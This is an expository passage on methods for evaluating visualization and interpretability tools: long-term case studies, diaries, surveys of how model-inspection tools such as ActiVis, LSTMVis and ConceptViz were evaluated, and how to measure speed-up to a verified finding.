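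The weekly meetings also showed which features people forgot. The biologist copied a gene's identifier into another program to look it up, although Seo had taught her to use HCE's built-in viewer. The meteorologist complained that he could see only one scatterplot at a time, although Seo had demonstrated how to open several. After a reminder, he used several scatterplots to find out when the curved relationship no longer held. Both might have remembered these features in a short session straight after training.

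Working with real data also exposed a fault in HCE. The statistician's dataset covered about 1,000 people and 150 variables, with about 40% of the values missing. HCE treated missing values as zeros, which pulled its fitted lines down and produced false perfect correlations. The developers added an option to exclude missing values. An evaluator who supplies a tidy dataset for a laboratory test is unlikely to find a problem like this.

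All three participants liked HCE, but it changed their work by different amounts. For two of them, the effect is hard to place on a scale from "useless" to "useful". The statistician did most of her early data exploration with it. The biologist planned to start future projects with it but still relied on two other programs for her main analysis.

Seo and Shneiderman also sent a questionnaire to people who had downloaded HCE. They got replies from 83, about 9% of those they reached, and analysed the answers of the 57 who had used it enough to comment. Most of those who answered the question thought HCE had improved how they analysed data. Seo and Shneiderman warn that disappointed users were probably less likely to reply. Leaving out people who had barely tried HCE would also make the results more favourable, because some may have stopped after finding it unhelpful.

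### Diaries and later interviews

Weekly visits take up a lot of the evaluator's time, so some researchers let participants do more of the recording. Saraiya and colleagues did this in 2006, when they followed biologists and bioinformaticians analysing real gene data. Kang and Stasko write in *Examining the Use of a Visual Analytics System for Sensemaking Tasks* that the participants kept a diary of their analysis, the insights they gained, the charts and actions that led to each insight, and what went well or badly.

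The diaries let the researchers follow the whole analysis from raw data to conclusions and see how people combined separate insights over time. A two-hour session would have captured some of the insights but not the conclusions people later drew from them. Saraiya's thesis, *Insight-Based Studies for Pathway and Microarray Visualization Tools*, says that evaluators can also apply the scoring scheme from the earlier laboratory study to long-term studies, so they could rate a diary entry for domain value when somebody writes it and again once its consequences are clear.

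Kang and Stasko had much less contact with users in their own 2012 study of Jigsaw, a program that helps people find connections between the names, places and other items in a collection of documents. They chose six people who had already used it for two to 14 months and interviewed each once for 45–60 minutes.

Some of the six got results that mattered in their jobs. A police analyst used Jigsaw to find an address where a wanted person might be, which helped the police make an arrest. A fraud investigator searched about 100,000 of a suspect's emails and found a motive. An aerospace researcher used Jigsaw to match proposals from the American and European plans for air traffic control, and published the work. She also compared Jigsaw's matches with those her team had made by hand and found them similar, which is better evidence than her opinion of the software.

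Jigsaw's makers designed it for exploring large collections, but people also used it in ways they had not planned. One analyst loaded only about a dozen CVs at a time, because each listed so many colleagues, employers and publications. Some people used the charts mainly to present connections they had already found, and others wanted to keep adding documents until Jigsaw became a permanent database. A laboratory test with one fixed collection could not have shown any of these uses.

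All six users spent a lot of time preparing their data. Jigsaw often missed names or labeled other words as names, and users had to correct it by hand. Many used the program only now and then, forgot some of its functions and had to go back to the tutorials. Four asked for reusable lists of names, which Jigsaw already offered. An evaluator who prepares the data in advance and sits beside the participant will not see how long preparation takes or which functions users forget. Interpretability tools could also require a lot of preparation, because somebody has to run a model over millions of tokens and store the results before a feature browser can display anything.

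These accounts were from memory, and one interview cannot establish the order of events over 14 months. The arrest and the publication are easier to check than claims like the police analyst's about Jigsaw, that "it would have been impossible without it". The analyst had previously read the reports individually and tried to remember the connections. The interview could not show whether that method would have produced the same address a day or a week later.

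### Where one scientist spent six months

*Scientists’ sense making when hypothesizing about disease mechanisms from expression data* (Mirel and Görg, 2014) provides the most detailed record of a single investigation. Mirel and Görg followed one biomedical researcher for six months as she tried to explain why some people with heart failure did not respond to beta-blockers. They recorded 15 hours of her work with visualization tools, interviewed her for 20 hours, and collected her laboratory notebook, sketches and annotated articles. By the end, she and her team had a hypothesis, a grant proposal and the beginnings of a paper.

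Mirel and Görg divided her work into six stages. She first narrowed down a list of genes, then looked at how pairs of them interacted. After that, she read for background, read again to work out causes, drew diagrams that led to a hypothesis, and read more while writing up. Visualization tools were central only to the first two stages, which took up 13% of the weeks. She did most of her explanatory reasoning in the other 87%, though she sometimes went back to the charts.

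Most of the first stage also took place away from the tools. It lasted three weeks but included only five and a half hours with them, and she spent the rest studying printed tables of genes. The hours with the tools went mostly on layout:

| Activity | Share of the time | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Arranging networks on the screen | 62% | 3 hours 25 minutes |
| Setting up views | 15% | 50 minutes |
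| Studying patterns and groups | 11% | 35 minutes |
| Formatting copied tables in Word | 9% | 30 minutes |
| Choosing colours | 3% | 10 minutes |

A laboratory session might have covered the 35 minutes she spent studying patterns but missed nearly everything that turned them into a hypothesis. A tool that arranged the networks instantly would have saved her less than three and a half hours at this stage of a six-month project, whereas one that helped her choose better genes could have saved her weeks of reading about the wrong ones. The tool's log would show only the first saving, because she did that reading elsewhere.

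Mirel and Görg acknowledge that one person's working habits may not be typical. They also estimated her reading time from notebook dates and her own reports, did not study her discussions with colleagues, and did not directly observe the moments when she put her ideas together. So the study shows that most of the explaining happened away from the visualization tools, but not exactly how it happened.

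Preim and Joshi reviewed several of these long studies and report that the experts always began with clear questions, although surprising results often led to new ones. This is awkward for people who design tools for open-ended exploration. It may partly reflect who took part, since busy professionals are more likely to seek out an unfamiliar tool when they already have a problem to solve. Evaluators still have a reason to watch how people's questions change, and not to assume that they start with none.

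### A twelve-week study of an interpretability team

Suppose four researchers are studying a language model that drafts contracts. The model sometimes makes optional terms binding by writing "shall" where the instructions used "may". The researchers want to know why, and a toolmaker wants to know whether a feature browser helps them find out.

The evaluator first records how the team works now. One notebook, a document that mixes code with its results, prints the 20 texts on which a feature fires most strongly. A separate script removes a feature and measures how the drafts change. The team keeps its descriptions of features in a spreadsheet and posts strange examples in a group chat. The browser would replace the notebook and the spreadsheet but not the script or the chat, so the evaluator also has to watch how the team uses those two. The main question is whether the browser leads the team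 to features that turn out to explain the error.

| Weeks | Work | State of the browser |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | The team works as usual while the evaluator logs the notebook and script | Not installed |
| 3 | Training, using the team's own model | First version |
| 4–6 | A two-hour visit to the team every week | The makers fix faults and add small functions |
| 7–11 | A weekly call, with a visit every other week | No changes |
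| 12 | Final interviews, ratings by outside experts, and a draft report for the team to check | No changes |

In the first week, the team agrees on several levels of success. At the lowest, a description of a feature correctly predicts where it fires on new text. At the next, removing the feature changes the drafts as the team predicted. At a higher level, a fix reduces the error in contracts nobody used while developing it, and at the highest, another group reproduces a result. Twelve weeks should be long enough for the lower levels, but the evaluator may need to check back six months later about the highest.

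Every week, the evaluator collects:

- the browser's log, including searches, the features people opened and the time they spent;
- the log of the notebook and script, including each test and its result;
- diary entries about insights, dead ends and where each idea came from;
- notes on reading, conversations and other tools;
- the number of hours the makers spent helping, and what they did.

The notebook log matters because people may return to their old methods without saying so. If browser use falls from five hours a week to one, the team may have abandoned the browser, or they may have found their features and started testing them with the script. Evaluators can usually tell which happened by comparing the two logs.

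The evaluator also needs a record of every change to the model, the sparse autoencoder, the texts used to find examples, the software that writes explanations, and the browser. Each insight should be recorded with the versions in use at the time. This is more important for interpretability tools than for most charting software, because the thing people are studying can change during the evaluation. If the team retrains the autoencoder in week 8, feature 2,041 may represent something entirely different, and an old description will appear wrong.

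To guard against this, the evaluator can store the direction and example texts for every feature that somebody describes, and keep the old version available. The team can also choose 20 features at the start and look for their closest matches after each change. If the model or autoencoder has to change during weeks 7–11, the evaluator should analyse the weeks before and after separately. If each researcher opened 30 feature pages per week before the change and 50 per week afterwards, they might be exploring more, or they might just be looking for their old features.

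### Tracking what people believe

People who keep diaries record what they found but often leave out how their understanding of the model changed. Block and Ragan (2020), in *Micro-entries*, propose a more structured diary. Users answer prompts beside the main display about what pattern they notice and how they would explain it. The tool timestamps each answer, and the evaluator can also save what was on the screen. Users can revise an entry later, but the old version stays in the record. The tool can also prompt them to reconsider an earlier entry.

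Block and Ragan illustrate this with an invented user of Summit, a tool for inspecting image classifiers. The user looks at what the classifier has learned about the tench, a fish, and finds parts that seem to respond to fingers and human faces. In the first entry, the user asks whether tench are people or fish. In a later one, the user suggests that the training photographs show people holding up their catch.

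In the twelve-week study, one researcher's entries about a feature might look like this:

| Week | Version | What do you notice? | How do you explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1a | It fires on "shall" in nearly every contract. | It represents legal language. |
| 4 | 1b | It also fires on "must" in a recipe. | It represents obligation, not law. |
| 6 | 1c | It doesn't fire on "have to" in 18 of 20 text messages. | It represents obligation in formal instructions. |
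| 9 | 1d | Removing it makes "shall" rarer in contracts but hardly affects recipes. | The model uses it for contracts, and something else handles recipes. |

In a final interview, the researcher would probably give only the last explanation and might not remember believing the second one for two weeks. The entries also show that the researcher formed the first two ideas while reading examples in the browser, but needed the notebook and script to find out what was wrong with them. The toolmaker could then add a box for testing new text.

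Asking users for explanations may change what is being measured, as it does in think-aloud sessions. Block and Ragan note that users may invent an explanation because the tool asks for one, and that a badly timed question can interrupt another idea. Writing things down may also help users by leaving them less to remember. Block and Ragan had not tested micro-entries with real users or compared them with other methods, so the size of these effects was unknown.

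In the contract study, the evaluator could reduce the problem by asking the same two questions from week 1, before the browser is available. Any benefit from writing explanations would then occur both with and without the browser. The questions should also be optional during weeks 7–11, when the evaluator most wants to see normal work.

### Help, novelty and missing users

These studies are informative because the researcher works closely with the participants, but this also makes the results hard to interpret. Seo taught the participants, observed them, learned about their research problems and arranged changes to HCE when they asked. He picked people he had not worked with before, but two of them belonged to a laboratory where he had advised researchers on data analysis for two years. The participants may have benefited from talking regularly with somebody who knew a lot about data, whatever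 software they used. They also put up with several crashes, which ordinary users might not have.

If someone other than the builder runs the sessions, there is less pressure to be polite, but the help still has an effect. In the contract study, the same engineer could spend the same amount of time helping with the notebook in weeks 1 and 2. This would show some of what the engineer contributes, although two weeks is too short to show the effect of months of help.

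A new tool also gets extra attention because it is new. Shneiderman and Plaisant would find it compelling if dozens of software engineers eagerly adopted a tool and used it more and more over several months. A study of four to six weeks, like the HCE study, may end before the novelty wears off. Use can also fall when a tool is valuable. The heart researcher needed visualization tools mainly in the first stages of her project, so her logged use over six months would fall steeply even if those early hours were essential. Evaluators should compare use at the same stage of two projects, or see whether people return to the tool when they start another one.

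A study may miss its most useful criticism if it ignores the people who drop out. A job change probably has nothing to do with the software, but the HCE participant who left over mismatched expectations might have been less enthusiastic than the three who stayed. If those three benefited and the two who left would not have, the tool helped three people out of five, not three out of three. Evaluators should report how many people began and interview those who leave.

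The larger loss happens before the study starts, because the people who join are often already interested in the tool. HCIL's participants have often heard about the research and asked to try the prototypes. Around 150 people had downloaded Jigsaw, and Kang and Stasko chose six who had emailed them questions about it, so they heard from nobody who had given up on the first day. The fraud investigator said he was the only member of his team who used Jigsaw, because the others thought it was unreliable. The makers might have learned more from interviewing one of those colleagues than from another satisfied user. Preim and Joshi add that volunteers for long studies tend to be more comfortable with technology than average.

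These studies can therefore show that a tool is useful to some willing experts with enough support, but they are a poor way to estimate how many experts would find it useful. In the contract study, recruiting the whole team, including anyone who prefers the notebook, would be better than asking for volunteers.

### Who gets the credit

Suppose the contract team traces the error to the obligation feature and fixes it. Shneiderman and Plaisant concede that such a success is often difficult to attribute to a piece of software. Colleagues share new results, managers change priorities, and people get ideas from other researchers. Someone on the team might have heard about a similar feature at a conference in week 5.

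They reply with triangulation, checking whether several kinds of evidence agree. If observations, interviews and logs all show that people often use a certain function, the evaluator can be more confident that it is valuable. Different methods also reveal different problems. Preim and Joshi describe three long-term studies by Valiati and colleagues, each with a single expert and 12 to 18 hours of observation. The experts mentioned some of the tool's problems in interviews, but the researchers found many others by watching.

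Triangulation works well for establishing what happened. If the browser's log shows that a researcher opened the obligation feature on Tuesday, the diary first describes it that afternoon, and the notebook contains no earlier test of it, the researcher very probably found it in the browser. If the diary instead mentions the conference, or the notebook had already printed the feature in week 2, there is less reason to credit the browser with the discovery.

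Agreement between sources is less helpful when they share a bias. A diary and an interview both depend on the same person's memory and opinions, and if an evaluator's weekly visit prompts people to open the browser, the log will include that use too. Frequent use is also weak evidence of value. In her first stage, the heart researcher spent most of her time with the tools arranging networks. All the records could show this, but that wouldn't mean the time was well spent.

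Even a perfect record of the twelve weeks would cover only what the team did with the browser available. It could show that they found the feature with the browser in week 4, but not whether they would have found it with the notebook a week later, or at all. Shneiderman and Plaisant hope for much larger studies, in which three to ten researchers follow hundreds of users over one to three years. These would show whether the same pattern holds across many teams and would depend less on a few enthusiasts. But to estimate how much sooner the teams made their findings because of the tool, an evaluator would also need comparable teams working without it.

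## How model-inspection tools have been evaluated

Researchers have published hundreds of visual tools for working with machine-learning models, but few studies of these tools last as long as the contract team's twelve weeks. In a typical paper, researchers demonstrate their tool on one to three worked examples and report comments from a few experts who tried it briefly.

### What 52 papers offered as evidence

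Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, examined what this evidence can support. From 414 candidates, they selected 76 papers that presented an interactive tool, explained how people could use it to change a model or its data, and included an evaluation. They read 52 of these closely, spending two to three hours on each. Twenty-five of the papers listed interpreting a model's behaviour as a purpose, and 15 listed finding and fixing its errors.

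| What the paper included | Papers (of 52) |
|---|---|
| A case study or usage scenario | 52 |
| Users' opinions of the tool | 34 |
| An action somebody actually took because of an insight | 27 |
| A description or measurement of an action's effect on the modelling pipeline | 19 |
| An action taken by an expert | 15 |
| A measurement of how well users performed | 8 |

The actions included correcting training labels, removing layers from a network and changing the learning rate. In 12 of the 27 papers that reported a real action, only the toolmakers had acted, in examples they designed themselves. Another 15 papers described only actions that somebody might take, and ten described none. Of the 52 papers, 33 gave no concrete evidence that the tool had affected a model, although Subramonyam and Hullman had chosen only papers that explained how their tool could do so.

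The exact counts depend on some individual judgements, because the two researchers agreed on their categories using five shared papers and then each coded a separate part of the sample. But the gap between 52 case studies and 19 reported effects is too large for a few borderline decisions to explain. The researchers did not intend the sample to represent the whole field.

Most of the papers also accepted experts' insights without checking them. If an expert said a neuron detected corners, the paper usually treated this as a finding. A couple of papers tested whether an insight held for other inputs or models, or confirmed it with a second technique. Without such a check, a confident misreading, like that of the participant who thought the false income spike at age 38 made sense, could be counted as a success in a case study.

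### From one success to a general claim

Subramonyam and Hullman object most strongly to papers that draw general conclusions from a few examples. One good example shows that a tool can help somebody at least once, but showing that it improves models on average requires many more cases and a baseline for what experts do without it.

The examples in a paper are also unlikely to be typical. If a team inspects 40 features in its new browser and publishes the three most interesting, readers cannot tell whether the other 37 taught the team anything. Subramonyam and Hullman found that papers rarely described how their examples were chosen. They name one exception, *LSTMVis* (2016), which describes exploring many possible analyses before choosing which to present.

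Familiar data also makes success easier. Nine of the papers used ImageNet, seven used CIFAR-10 and six used MNIST, all image collections that machine-learning researchers know very well. They already know that models confuse certain handwritten digits, so a toolmaker can keep adjusting a display until it shows this confusion. That doesn't prove the display would reveal a pattern nobody knew about. Several teams also evaluated their tool with the same experts they had consulted while designing it, so the tool may have suited those experts unusually well.

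Subramonyam and Hullman don't think every toolmaker should run a large experiment. Many of these papers resemble design studies, in which researchers work on a real problem with experts, build something to help, and record what they learned. Design studies are an established and legitimate form of visualization research, and it may be too early to expect results that other teams can replicate. The problem arises when a paper uses such a study to claim that human knowledge improves machine learning in general, or cites earlier tools as having "achieved great success".

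Subramonyam and Hullman recommend that papers report how long people need to learn the tool, where users became confused or failed, and how the model performed before and after any change. Toolmakers should also report how much time and effort they spent finding their examples. Subramonyam and Hullman call these suggestions tentative because they had not tested whether better reporting would improve research. But following them would take far less work than a long-term study, and a team that reported inspecting 40 features to find its examples would give readers a much better idea of what to expect.

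### A larger count from 2026

A survey from July 2026 covers more papers but addresses a narrower question. In *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*, Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (2026) coded 184 papers from ten years of IEEE VIS, the main visualization conference. About 60% reported concrete actions people took within the tool, such as changing a model's settings or correcting labels. Another 12.5% reported actions outside it, for example in code, while 12% described only imagined actions and 15% reported none.

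Nearly three-quarters of these papers reported a real action, compared with about half in the 2023 review. The two teams selected papers differently and used different definitions, so the higher share doesn't necessarily mean that evaluations have improved. Xing and colleagues also didn't record whether the reported actions helped.

Their conclusion that the survey provides "unequivocal evidence" of the merits of using visual analytics in machine learning is therefore too strong. A researcher who changes a setting in a tool adds some of their knowledge to the model, but the change may make the model worse. The researcher might also have made the same change with a script.

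Xing and colleagues found that the 15% of papers without any action mostly aimed to help people understand a model, and that it was unclear how this understanding would lead to improvements. An interpretability tool can still be valuable even if nobody changes the model, since a researcher may learn something true and important about it, but then the evaluation has to check that what they learned is true.

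### Insight coding with five experts

The study of Evolutionary Visual Exploration (EVE), a framework for exploring data with many variables, is one of the closest attempts to apply insight coding. EVE's prototype shows users scatterplots, which they rate from one to five. An algorithm then combines the variables in new ways to produce more plots like the ones they preferred. The prototype contains a learning algorithm but does not help people inspect one, so the study is more useful here as an example of method than as evidence about interpretability tools.

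Boukhelifa et al. (2013), in *Evolutionary Visual Exploration*, tested the prototype with five experts from outside visualization. A later chapter, Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and Lutton (2018), in *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems*, describes three tasks that the experts did in order:

1. They played a game that involved finding a pattern, which tested whether they could operate the tool.
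2. They used the tool to show something they already knew about their own data.
3. They explored the same data with a research question or hypothesis they had prepared.

The order of the tasks makes a failure easier to interpret. If an expert does well in the first two tasks but finds nothing in the third, the controls are probably not the cause. The first task also helped the experts gain confidence, though it took some of their time.

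The experts formulated their research questions better and came up with new hypotheses. Another team repeating the study couldn't expect the same findings, because each expert brought different data and questions, but Boukhelifa and colleagues point out that the team could reuse the tasks, their order and the coding scheme. An evaluator of feature browsers could do the same, with each researcher bringing a different language model.

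In a separate experiment, Boukhelifa and colleagues hid a curved relationship between two variables in a five-variable dataset and asked people to find a view that revealed a particular pattern. People who searched more consistently tended to reach an answer sooner. This experiment tested whether people could find something known to be there, while the study with experts tested whether the tool helped them with questions they cared about. Boukhelifa and colleagues also reviewed 19 papers that evaluated interactive machine-learning systems, including two of their own, and found that most examined only one aspect of the system.

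### An hour in place of several months

Some toolmakers have tried shorter versions of the long-term case study. In *mVis in the Wild*, Chegini, Bernard and colleagues describe two "stripped-down" case studies of mVis, a program for exploring and labelling datasets. In each, one researcher used the program in their own office, on data they already knew, while thinking aloud. The sessions lasted 55 and 42 minutes.

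The first researcher had spent over a year studying 718 users of an online collaboration platform. Using mVis, she noticed that people who joined chats rarely left comments, and she separated active users from inactive ones. She said that understanding the data "would have been so much easier" with the program a year earlier. The second researcher had sensor data about daily activities and found one measurement that distinguished lying down from all the other activities. Both wanted to compare old and new groupings of the data, which mVis did not support.

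These sessions helped identify missing functions but provided little evidence of long-term value. A facilitator imported the data, cleaned at least one of the datasets and sat beside the participants to help. Jigsaw's users spent a lot of time on this kind of preparation, so a researcher working alone might have found mVis much less convenient. Chegini and colleagues concluded that mVis was easy to use and quick to learn, though both participants asked for more interactive help. The team described the study as preliminary and left the full long-term version for later.

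#### ActiVis at Facebook

*ActiVis* (2017) describes a much longer collaboration, most of it before the evaluation. Over 12 months, the developers held design sessions with more than 15 researchers, engineers and data scientists at Facebook. The tool shows how strongly a network's neurons respond to particular examples or groups of examples. The first version showed only one example at a time, so users couldn't compare examples. The second allowed comparisons but overwhelmed users with detail when the model was large. The developers fixed both problems and added the tool to Facebook's machine-learning platform.

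*ActiVis* reports an evaluation with three employees. Each attended one 60-minute session, in which they answered questions about their usual work and explored their own text classifiers. One participant, a data scientist, saw that some neurons never activated and that some very different texts produced surprisingly similar patterns, so she decided to change the training settings. *ActiVis* does not report whether her model improved.

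In another part of the ActiVis paper, a research scientist called Alice notices inactive neurons and trains a better version of the model. Her story is a usage scenario that the makers wrote after talking to several teams, though readers could easily mistake it for evidence from an observed session. The deployment shows that Facebook's engineers could open ActiVis with a few extra lines of code, but it doesn't show how many kept using it. The makers planned a longitudinal study of how ActiVis affected model training.

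#### What web traffic can show

LSTMVis is a tool for inspecting recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and store what they have read in a list of numbers called a hidden state. The user selects a phrase, and the tool searches for other passages that activate the same parts of the hidden state. Its makers released it in June 2016 and adapted the long-term case study by measuring public interest in the tool over 300 days.

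The website had about 5,600 visitors in its first week, nearly half of them from social media, where the makers had advertised. After 300 days, it had about 19,500 page views. But only 10% of users tried the online demonstration, and most of those opened only the datasets from the introductory video. On the code-sharing site GitHub, about 400 people had starred the project and more than 95 had copied it to make their own changes.

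These figures cover far more people than a case study can, but they lack the close observation that makes a case study useful. Page views mainly measure curiosity. Copying the code is better evidence of serious interest, though some people who copy a project never run it. The website's records would also miss anyone who installed LSTMVis on their own computer and used it every day.

One outside user's experience provides stronger evidence. After LSTMVis was released, a genomics researcher contacted its makers and used it to debug a network that predicts where proteins bind to DNA. He noticed that one layer used very few of its available states and that another contained errors from a badly aligned component. These observations helped him plan later experiments, and his conversations with the makers led to several new functions. He used the tool repeatedly on a real problem, but he was only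 one user and had sought it out himself.

The makers also tested one of their own insights further than most. When they selected a noun phrase in newspaper text, nearly all the matching passages were noun phrases too. This suggested that the network distinguished noun phrases from verb phrases, but *LSTMVis* acknowledges that the tool could not confirm it. The makers therefore calculated the hidden-state patterns for all the multi-word phrases in a labelled collection, and found that the two types formed separate groups. This is still a demonstration by the makers, but it doesn't depend on a few well-chosen matches.

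### Tools from 2025 and 2026

Recent tools mostly rely on the same kinds of evidence. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) is a tool for comparing several explanations of the same random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. It shows the rules in those trees beside estimates, from three methods, of how much each input contributed to a prediction, so that users can see where the explanations conflict.

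Two visualization experts and one meteorological data expert each tried XALIGN in a single think-aloud session, using a model of weather data. All three strongly agreed that they would use it on other datasets and agreed that they could identify the inputs that drove a prediction. Only one agreed that they understood why the model had made the prediction, and the other two were unsure. The meteorological expert, who knew less about explanation methods, found it harder to connect the rules with the other displays.

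The experts also thought XALIGN would help them avoid trusting a model too much. The study did not test this prediction by giving them a faulty model. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues describe the sessions as initial feedback, not evidence of long-term use, and propose long-term case studies as a next step. They also leave for future work the stage where users act on a contradiction by improving the data or the model.

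*ConceptViz* (2025) reports a more structured study of a tool for exploring sparse autoencoder features. Twelve computer science students, three with experience in explainability research, each attended one session of about 80 minutes. After training, they spent 20 minutes looking for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and 20 minutes exploring a topic they chose. They then rated the tool, and average scores ranged from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5.

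The *ConceptViz* study had no comparison tool, so its high ratings could reflect politeness or the novelty of exploring a language model. The paper also reports that many participants found unexpected behaviour in features, but it gives no count or check of these insights. Twelve participants explored for 20 minutes each and had agreed to let the researchers record what they did, so coders could have counted the insights from those four hours, rated them and tested a sample on new text. *ConceptViz* acknowledges that its guided tasks may not capture the complexity of real research.

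The paper's two worked examples, completed by two experts, give a better idea of what the tool can reveal. One expert opened a feature with the automatic explanation "references to plants and plant-related topics". The display drew attention to a text that activated the feature strongly but did not fit the explanation, because "plant" in that text meant a factory. The expert typed in new sentences, then artificially strengthened the feature while the model continued a story about a garden, and the story filled up with botanical words. The expert concluded that the feature mainly recognized the word "plant" but also associated it with vegetation. This analysis goes well beyond reading snippets, but it is one expert's work on one feature and does not show what the 12 students usually managed.

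In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) evaluate their tool only by demonstrating it themselves. The tool starts with a prepared list of concepts, such as foods and animals, and finds matching features in each of 26 layers of a small Google language model. It then draws features with similar directions close together. In one view, features for sugar, honey and bees linked food and animals. A search for "fox" kept returning features about Fox News, with a feature for wolves nearby.

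The Fox News result may reveal something about the model, or it may come from the search method. The tool finds features by comparing the concept with each feature's automatic explanation, so it can miss a fox feature with a bad explanation, as Yan and colleagues recognize. Their examples show that the tool can produce interesting patterns, but the researchers did not study whether other people would notice those patterns or interpret them correctly.

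They obtained the explanations through Neuronpedia, and their tool links to its feature pages. This is evidence that other researchers find Neuronpedia useful enough to build on as a source of data, but not that visitors make discoveries by browsing it. A visitor count would not establish that either, as the LSTMVis demonstration showed.

A widely used tool can also have serious gaps. Neuronpedia lets people test features on their own text and change a model's output by adjusting a feature, but Kerrigan and colleagues note that it doesn't direct users to the features that matter for a particular classification task. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) argues that the usual practice of examining features one at a time does little to help users find rare features or families of related concepts. An evaluator could test this by giving similar researchers different feature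 browsers and comparing the rare features they find and confirm.

### Testing what users know about the method

A participant may also fail because they don't understand the mathematics behind a display. Xia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Literacy*, propose measuring this knowledge separately. They define "model literacy" as a user's knowledge of how an analysis method turns data into results and how to interpret those results. For a feature browser, this would include knowing what a sparse autoencoder does, which is different from knowing about the language model under inspection.

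Xia and colleagues tested the idea on two methods for drawing data with many variables as a two-dimensional scatterplot. Principal component analysis (PCA) makes each axis a weighted mixture of the original variables. t-SNE is designed to keep similar items close together, but the distance between two far-apart points can be meaningless, so someone who can read an ordinary scatterplot may easily misread a t-SNE plot. This matters for model-inspection tools because 16 of the 52 papers in Subramonyam and Hullman's review used t-SNE or similar projections.

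Forty-seven university students answered questions about a wine dataset, and the analysis included 44 of them. They got 97% of the basic scatterplot questions right, so they could read the charts. They did worse on questions about how the methods worked (68% for PCA and 71% for t-SNE), and worse still when they had to use that knowledge to interpret a plot (58% and 57%).

Students who knew more about a method usually interpreted its plots better, with a correlation of 0.65 for PCA and 0.45 for t-SNE. They were not reliably faster, and with PCA they tended to take longer, perhaps because they were reasoning carefully instead of guessing.

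The results support measuring this knowledge, but they don't show that teaching it would improve performance. General ability or effort could explain why some students did well on both kinds of question. The knowledge questions always came first, so they may have reminded students of ideas they needed later. Each method had only five knowledge questions, and answers to the PCA questions were not very consistent (a reliability of 0.41, where 1 is perfect). Xia and colleagues have not tested the idea with experts or with a model-inspection tool.

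Giving participants a short quiz before they explore could help explain results like the meteorological expert's difficulty with XALIGN. One ConceptViz participant similarly remarked that choosing a layer requires knowing that early layers tend to detect concrete patterns and later ones more abstract concepts. If only participants with low quiz scores misread a display, better training might solve the problem, but if high scorers misread it too, the display probably needs to change.

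### Why researchers rarely use the full methods

Insight coding and long-term studies need experts, who are scarce in interpretability. Insight coding needs one group to explore and another to rate the insights. Chegini and colleagues note that experts are sometimes unavailable or unwilling to take part. The XALIGN study had only one participant who knew the weather data. Subramonyam and Hullman found that teams asked the same few people to help with both design and evaluation.

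Models also change quickly. LSTMVis, a tool for inspecting recurrent networks, came out in 2016. The transformer was introduced a year later and soon replaced recurrent networks in most language research. By the end of a two-year study of LSTMVis, few language researchers might still have needed the tool, however good the evidence. Long studies can still produce findings that outlast a model, such as how people come to trust a false explanation, but they are less attractive to a toolmaker deciding whether to improve the current version.

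Publication schedules probably add to the problem. Conferences such as IEEE VIS are annual, and a team that spends a year observing users may see somebody else publish a similar tool first. A new tool with a few case studies is often enough for a paper, as the 52 reviewed papers show. Once the paper is out, the team has less reason to study the same tool for another year.

Short studies can also be the sensible choice. Chegini and colleagues argue that a tool in early development benefits more from small studies that reveal faults than from a demanding experiment. This argument is much weaker for a tool that a company has already deployed, as Facebook had with ActiVis.

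## Whether a tool speeds discovery

When toolmakers say that an interpretability tool speeds up research, as *Announcing Neuronpedia* does, they are comparing two lengths of time:

speed-up = average time to a verified finding without the tool / average time to a verified finding with it

Both averages have to cover similar people working on similar problems. Suppose researchers with a notebook take an average of 30 hours to find and confirm the feature behind an error in a contract-drafting model, and similar researchers with a feature browser take 20. The browser's speed-up is 1.5. A speed-up below 1 means the tool slowed people down. The hours should include learning the tool and preparing the data, which took up much of Jigsaw users' time.

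Time to discovery is measured up to a verified finding, because people can always finish sooner by checking less. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who use AI to draft a brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and hands it over after six minutes. The second analyst's time is shorter, but somebody else will have to find the mistakes.

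Something similar happened in an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, whose results Lijo reanalyses. Management consultants did a task that the researchers knew GPT-4 handled badly. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes, and 60.0% got the right answer. The second group was 1.44 times as fast. But dividing each group's average time by its share of correct answers gives about 45 minutes per correct answer without AI and 44 with it, so almost all of the gain disappears.

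The usual measures of exploratory tools don't provide this ratio. A high insight rate can come from trivial or false observations, and somebody who reports 20 guesses an hour may never confirm one. Time to first insight has the same problem and also ignores everything later. In the invented session about "shall" and "must", the researcher had a first insight after two minutes but needed 11 to reach the idea worth testing. A successful case study provides, at best, the time one team took with the tool, but no time without it for comparison.

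Evaluators also have to say which average they used. Suppose a browser lengthens a one-hour problem to two hours but shortens a 20-hour problem to ten. The total falls from 21 hours to 12, a speed-up of 1.75. The plain average of the two problems' speed-ups, 0.5 and 2, is 1.25. Their geometric mean, which many statistical analyses of time estimate, is 1, meaning no speed-up. Lijo recommends comparing total or average hours, because managers mostly want to know how many hours a tool saves. That seems right for research too, as long as the evaluator also reports how the tool did on short and long problems.

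### People who never find the answer

Some participants will not yet have made a discovery when the study ends. Suppose ten researchers use a browser and ten use a notebook, with a limit of 20 hours.

| | Browser | Notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Found and confirmed the answer | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average time of those who succeeded | 10 hours | 6 hours |
| Average time if everyone else counts as 20 hours | 12 hours | 14.4 hours |

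Comparing only the people who succeeded makes the notebook look much faster than the browser, because the only notebook users who finished were the quickest ones or those with the easiest problems. Counting everyone who did not finish as taking 20 hours gives the browser a speed-up of 1.2 within the time limit. The true ratio could be larger, because the six unsuccessful notebook users might have needed 30 hours or might never have found the answer.

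The evaluator can avoid guessing by reporting what share of each group had succeeded after 5, 10 and 20 hours. The evaluator can also compare median times. If the browser group's median is 11 hours and more than half of the notebook group is still searching after 20 hours, the notebook group's median is at least 1.8 times the browser group's.

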